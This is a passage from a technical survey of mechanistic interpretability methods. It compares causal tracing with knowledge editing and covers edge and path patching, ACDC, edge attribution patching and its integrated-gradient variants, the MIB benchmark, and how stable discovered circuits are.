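Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting representations to zero, so the known problems with noise are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some happen to, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others add to the residual stream. This puzzles them because transformers usually work badly when their layers are swapped, so it should matter where information enters the stream. More broadly, they argue that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing requires knowing which weights to change. They still credit tracing with showing the importance of MLPs at the last token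 of the subject, where ROME works best.

Several later studies found a closer match between tracing effects and editing success. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers of Gemma 3 beat editing the last three layers on four of five measures, but three of those gains were less than half a percentage point. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with editing success across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers.

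These studies mostly test whether tracing identifies good layers in general, while Hase and colleagues tested whether choosing a layer from each fact's own tracing result works better than using the same layer for every fact. Both sets of results can be right, since some layers are better than others for nearly every fact.

Choosing a separate layer for each fact may help little, even when the best layer is known. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) used ROME to edit 82 facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well each edit matched the change needed in other languages. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24, and no single layer was best for more than 27 facts. But picking the best layer for every fact with hindsight reduced the mismatch by only 0.09 to 0.14 and left it at about 0.8.

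A high patching score can point to the wrong layers for steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) patched activations from questions with a time cue into the same questions without one, and separately steered the models at each layer. Across layers, patching effect and steering success correlated at −0.67, −0.82 and −0.98 in three models and at zero in a fourth. Steering worked well at early layers where patching did almost nothing. One possible reason is that patching a late activation copies in an answer that is already computed, while a fixed vector works better when enough layers remain to process it.

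Attribution patching has a similar limitation when used to choose which parts of a model to edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from later ones that extract it for the output. Edits guided by attribution patching or causal tracing changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. According to the paper, this makes the edits less robust because the lookup components can still supply the original fact.

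## From nodes to edges: what finer patching separates and what it leaves

Patching a node sends its new output to every later component that reads from it, so the measured effect combines all of them. Edge patching changes what one receiver gets and leaves the other receivers with the original. The residual stream makes this easy, because the input to a node is the sum of the outputs of all the nodes with an edge to it, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write it. Let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the outputs of the sender *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and let $x_v$ be the input to the receiver *v*. To noise the edge from *u* to *v*, the experimenter swaps one term in the sum,

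$$x_v \;\rightarrow\; x_v + (z'_u - z_u),$$

and lets *v* and everything after it recompute. The edge effect is the resulting change in the metric.

If the receiver is the model's output, the edge effect is the sender's direct effect, which is enough to distinguish the two small networks with identical node effects. If the receiver is an attention head, its query, key and value inputs have separate edges, so the experimenter can tell whether the sender changes where the head attends or what the head copies.

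### Patching a whole path

Path patching extends this from a single connection to a chosen route through the model. In the original version, Wang and colleagues changed what one attention head sent to the query, key or value of one or more later heads, or to the logits. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised it to any set of paths from input to output.

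Their method rewrites the model so that every path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a residual stream. Its output is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path. The experimenter can use the corrupted input for one occurrence and the clean input for the other three. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 2, and *x* is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

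| Path that receives the corrupted input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Straight to the output | 3 | −1 |
| Through $f_0$ only | 2 | −2 |
| Through $f_1$ only | 3 | −1 |
| Through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ | 3 | −1 |
| All four | 0 | −4 |

The four separate changes add up to −5, although corrupting all four paths together changes the output by only −4. Corrupting either of the two paths into $f_1$ is enough to turn it off, so the full effect of losing $f_1$ is counted twice, once for each path. Isolating the paths removes the ambiguity about which route an effect takes, but the paths still interact.

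Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that a model's output with some paths corrupted is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. They use it to test hypotheses by listing the paths that supposedly matter, corrupting all the others, and measuring how far the output departs from the original model's.

One of their tests concerned induction, the mechanism by which a model that has seen "Nathan" completes a later "N" with "athan". In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in the next layer uses this mark to find what followed the earlier "N". This account predicts that the induction head's key depends only on the path through the previous-token head, while its query and value come directly from the tokens.

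Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model without MLPs, on 100,000 passages of ordinary text. On their scale, 0% means a hypothesis is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads do nothing, and 100% means it reproduces the original loss on every token. The standard paths scored 28.2%. Several other first-layer heads also attend to their own position and pass on information about the token there, and adding the paths through them raised the score to 48.6%. The standard diagram therefore had the right heads but left out many of the connections that carry the behaviour.

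### Attribution scores for edges

The number of edges makes exact patching slow. In GPT-2 small, measuring all 32,491 takes as many runs for each prompt pair. The linear approximation works for edges too, and Hanna and colleagues credit Nanda with introducing it. The attribution score of an edge is

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} L\big(M(\text{clean})\big).$$

The node score uses the gradient at the sender's output, while the edge score uses the gradient at the receiver's input. A single backward pass produces both, so scoring every edge takes no more passes than scoring every node.

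The two kinds of score have a simple relation. A small change in $z_u$ makes the same change in the input of every receiver, because each of those inputs contains $z_u$ as a term. By the chain rule, the gradient at the sender's output is then the sum of the gradients at the receivers' inputs:

$$\nabla_{z_u} L = \sum_{v} \nabla_{x_v} L.$$

The gradient at a receiver's input already includes everything that the receiver passes on to later components. No route counts twice, since every path from *u* to the output leaves *u* through exactly one edge. Multiplying both sides by the change in the sender's output gives

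$$\hat{I}(u) = \sum_{v} \hat{I}(u \to v).$$

A node's attribution score is exactly the sum of its outgoing edges' scores as long as the gradients are taken before each receiver's layer normalisation, where the contributions still add.

The node in the earlier example has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95. If all of the indirect effect leaves through one edge, the node's two edges score +1.00 and −0.95, so both rank near the top, although the node itself scores only 0.05. A 5% overestimate of the indirect effect nearly erased the node's score, but it only changes the second edge's score to −0.9975.

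Exact edge effects don't always add up this way. Suppose *A* is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and *B* and *C* both copy *A*. The table compares three rules for the metric.

| | *Y* = *B* + *C* | *Y* = *BC* | *Y* = *B* + *C* − *BC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the edge from *A* to *B* | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Patch the edge from *A* to *C* | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Patch *A* itself | −2 | −1 | −1 |
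| Sum of the two edge attribution scores | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The second rule is an "and" and the third is an "or". In both, the edge attribution scores match the exact edge effects, but their sum does not match the node's exact effect. Adding the scores assumes that the edges do not interact, and so does calculating the node's own attribution score.

### ACDC

The first widely used program for finding circuits of edges relied on exact patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that researchers who worked out circuits by hand kept repeating the same patching routine, and automated it as ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input:

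1. Take the next node and one of its incoming edges.
2. Replace the signal on that edge with its corrupted value.
3. Measure how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the remaining graph.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

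ACDC keeps removed edges corrupted, so it measures each edge in the context of those it has already removed. When either of two edges is enough to preserve the behaviour, ACDC removes whichever it tests first. The other then becomes necessary and stays in the circuit.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the known circuit. But Conmy and colleagues found the method fragile. It did worse on the indirect-object task with the logit difference than with the KL divergence, and in one case the order in which it tested a node's incoming edges changed the result. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it performed poorly when the patches came from corrupted prompts, but it recovered one or both circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it replaced activations with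 zeros.

### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) replaced the search with a ranking. Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes an attribution score for every edge, averages the absolute scores over prompt pairs, and keeps the *k* edges with the highest averages.

One comparison of EAP with ACDC tested how well each separated the edges of known circuits from all other edges. EAP did best on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. ACDC did best on the docstring task, in which a small model predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. On the indirect-object task, the scores of edges in the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.140, compared with 0.008 for other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

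Edge attribution patching (EAP) gave inaccurate estimates of edge effects in the docstring model. Syed and colleagues patched every edge in the model and plotted the measured effects against the estimates. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. They take the slope to mean that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

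The two figures suggest that the slope is well below 1 because the estimates are noisy, and that halving them all would not make them accurate. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the two spreads, 1.02, so the estimates and the measured effects varied by almost the same amount.

The largest error, though, was a clear overestimate, on the edge from the model's input to the key of head 4 in layer 1. As Syed and colleagues gradually moved the signal on this edge from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose steeply at first and then flattened, ending far below the straight line that EAP extrapolates from the starting slope. The other edges with unusually large errors showed the same concave curve. Saturated attention is a possible cause, because the edge with the largest error leads into a key.

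EAP can beat ACDC despite such errors because the comparison depends only on the order of the edges. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend this combination.

EAP fails completely with some metrics. The KL divergence between the patched and clean predictions is never negative, and it is zero when nothing has been patched. The clean run is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so EAP gives every edge a score of zero. ACDC can use this metric because it patches edges and measures the resulting divergence directly. Syed and colleagues had to use task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

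### Averaging the gradient over blended inputs

Hanna and colleagues respond to zero gradients with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients to EAP. It blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in *m* steps, runs the model forwards and backwards on each blend, and averages the gradients:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big),$$

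where *e* and *e′* are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. They found five steps sufficient. If a function is flat at the clean prompt but not on the way to the corrupted one, some of the blends have a useful gradient. The same is true of the KL divergence, which is zero only for the unblended clean prompt.

They compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit retains when all other edges carry corrupted signals. The results depended heavily on the task. EAP-IG's small circuits were more faithful by about 0.1 on greater-than and by at least 0.2 on naming the country of a given capital. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact edge effects soon passed 0.8.

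EAP did worst on subject–verb agreement, where its circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges. It gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the model needs for almost everything. Many heads also had no incoming edges, and pruning them left the circuits with a target of 100 or 200 edges empty.

EAP-IG was better than EAP mainly at identifying the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its scores also correlated more closely with the exact effects on every task, always above 0.8. But its total error was not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all edges agreed with the exact ranking less well than EAP's did.

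We should not expect EAP-IG to converge on the exact effects, because blending the prompts moves every node at once. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identify a second problem in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, which is that EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, as if the activation changed at a constant rate. Suppose an activation changes by 1 in total, with 0.9 of the change in the first half of the path, where the metric rises by 1 per unit of activation, and 0.1 in the second half, where the slope is 0. The true effect is 0.9, but EAP-IG averages the two slopes and gives 0.5.

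Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, which gives 0.9 here. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in order of their patching effects, while EAP-IG may not. CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG, and its circuits were about as faithful.

### Nodes and edges on one benchmark

*MIB* includes attribution patching for both nodes and edges. One of its scores measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of every size from empty to the whole model. The table gives this score, where lower is better, for some of the models and tasks.

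| Task and model | Random edges | Node attribution patching | Node version with integrated gradients | EAP | EAP-IG | Exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not run |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 | not run |
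| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 | not run |

The edge circuits did better than the node circuits in every row, and on the science questions the node circuits were barely better than random ones. But the edge methods score connections between whole heads and MLPs, while the node methods score individual numbers in the components' output vectors, which *MIB* calls neurons. The difference could therefore come from the choice of units as well as from the use of edges.

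The way the benchmark counts size also favours edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including one of its neurons counts as a proportional share of them. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, which is 1.3% of the total. An edge circuit can include only the edge that matters, but a circuit that includes the whole head is counted as having all 409. *MIB* gives this as the likely reason for the poor results of node circuits. The results therefore show that edges describe a circuit more compactly, but give little evidence about whether node scores are less accurate.

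The score also gives little weight to small circuits. It is an area measured over the proportion of edges included, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges determine only a tenth of it. Researchers looking for a circuit that a person could understand are mainly interested in these small circuits.

Exact edge patching did best in GPT-2 small but much worse than its approximation in Qwen-2.5. *MIB* ran exact patching on fewer prompts because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Interactions between edges are the other likely cause, since exact patching measures each edge alone.

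### Many paths through one edge

Patching an edge separates a node's effect on one receiver from its effects on others, but it does not separate the paths into the sender or out of the receiver. If an experimenter patches the edge from a first-layer head to a second-layer head in GPT-2 small, the change can still reach the output through 1,024 combinations of the ten later layers. The effects along some of these routes may cancel each other, as they can in node patching.

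Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), measure complete paths instead. Suppose a path runs from *a* through *b* and *c* to the output. The procedure for one path is:

1. Compute how *a*'s output changes when *a* receives the corrupted input.
2. Add this change to *b*'s clean input, run *b* alone, and record how its output changes.
3. Add that change to *c*'s clean input, run *c* alone, and record how its output changes.
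4. Add the last change to the final residual stream and compute the logits.

Every node off the path keeps its clean output, and each node on the path passes its change only to the next node. In the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, this corresponds to corrupting a single copy of the input.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so the program cannot try them all. It starts at the logits, adds one node at a time towards the input, and drops any partial path whose effect is below a threshold. This assumes that a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends, which can be false when effects cancel. If a partial path has two extensions with nearly opposite effects, it may score close to zero, and the search may drop both.

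On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The version of their method that uses corrupted prompts matched exact edge patching on that task and model, with a distance score of 0.02 on *MIB*. In Qwen-2.5 it did worse than EAP, scoring 0.57 on the same task and 0.54 on multiple choice, compared with 0.15 and 0.07 for EAP. They suspect that the search found too few edges because Qwen-2.5 has many more layers than GPT-2 small. The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so they had to score each edge by summing the scores of its paths, which discards some of the detail the method was meant to provide.

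### How much the circuit varies

Edge methods usually select a few hundred edges from tens of thousands, and the selection can change when the prompts or settings do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small for individual prompts and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds variation.

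An average can still be reliable despite this. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error to about 3% of the mean. Selecting edges is less reliable, because a small change in the average can move an edge across the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one by resampling its prompts with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, so two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their edges. It was 0.790 for newly generated prompts and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, but the paraphrase figure excludes subject–verb agreement, for which they made no paraphrases.

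Changing the settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.086. One version summed the scores and replaced activations with averages, and the other took the median and used corrupted prompts. The index is low partly because the circuits differed in size. They had 28 and 10 edges and shared three, but even if the larger had contained all of the smaller, the index would have been only 0.357. The two circuits also worked about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. On the indirect-object task, the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that can do the task.

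Two circuits may therefore look different but work equally well. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by using ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence of random words, and the prompts differed only in how common the words were in the training data. There were three circuits for each combination of model and word-frequency range.

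Circuits for the same frequency range had an average Jaccard index between 0.385 and 0.795, depending on the model. For different ranges, the averages were only 0.013 to 0.032 lower. This difference was statistically reliable, but it may not mean that the model handles rare words differently. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one range improved performance on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

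Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many circuits that do the same job. We would expect this if a model has interchangeable edges and the algorithm keeps whichever one it tests last. In that case, finding that two circuits have different edges is poor evidence that their mechanisms differ, unless the researcher also runs each circuit on the other's prompts.

Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates and that there may be no single circuit that explains the whole task. Near-zero overlap is much stronger evidence than the small gaps between word frequencies, but by itself it still cannot rule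 out that the two groups of circuits are two descriptions of one computation.

How a researcher tests a circuit can hide these problems. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit, so they effectively test nodes rather than edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. They also compared EAP-IG with ACDC at the same circuit sizes. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. Ranking edges independently can select edges that do not connect to one another, and *MIB*'s emphasis on large circuits would largely hide this.

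Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their prompts at least 100 times and report how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeat the extraction and keep only the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments.
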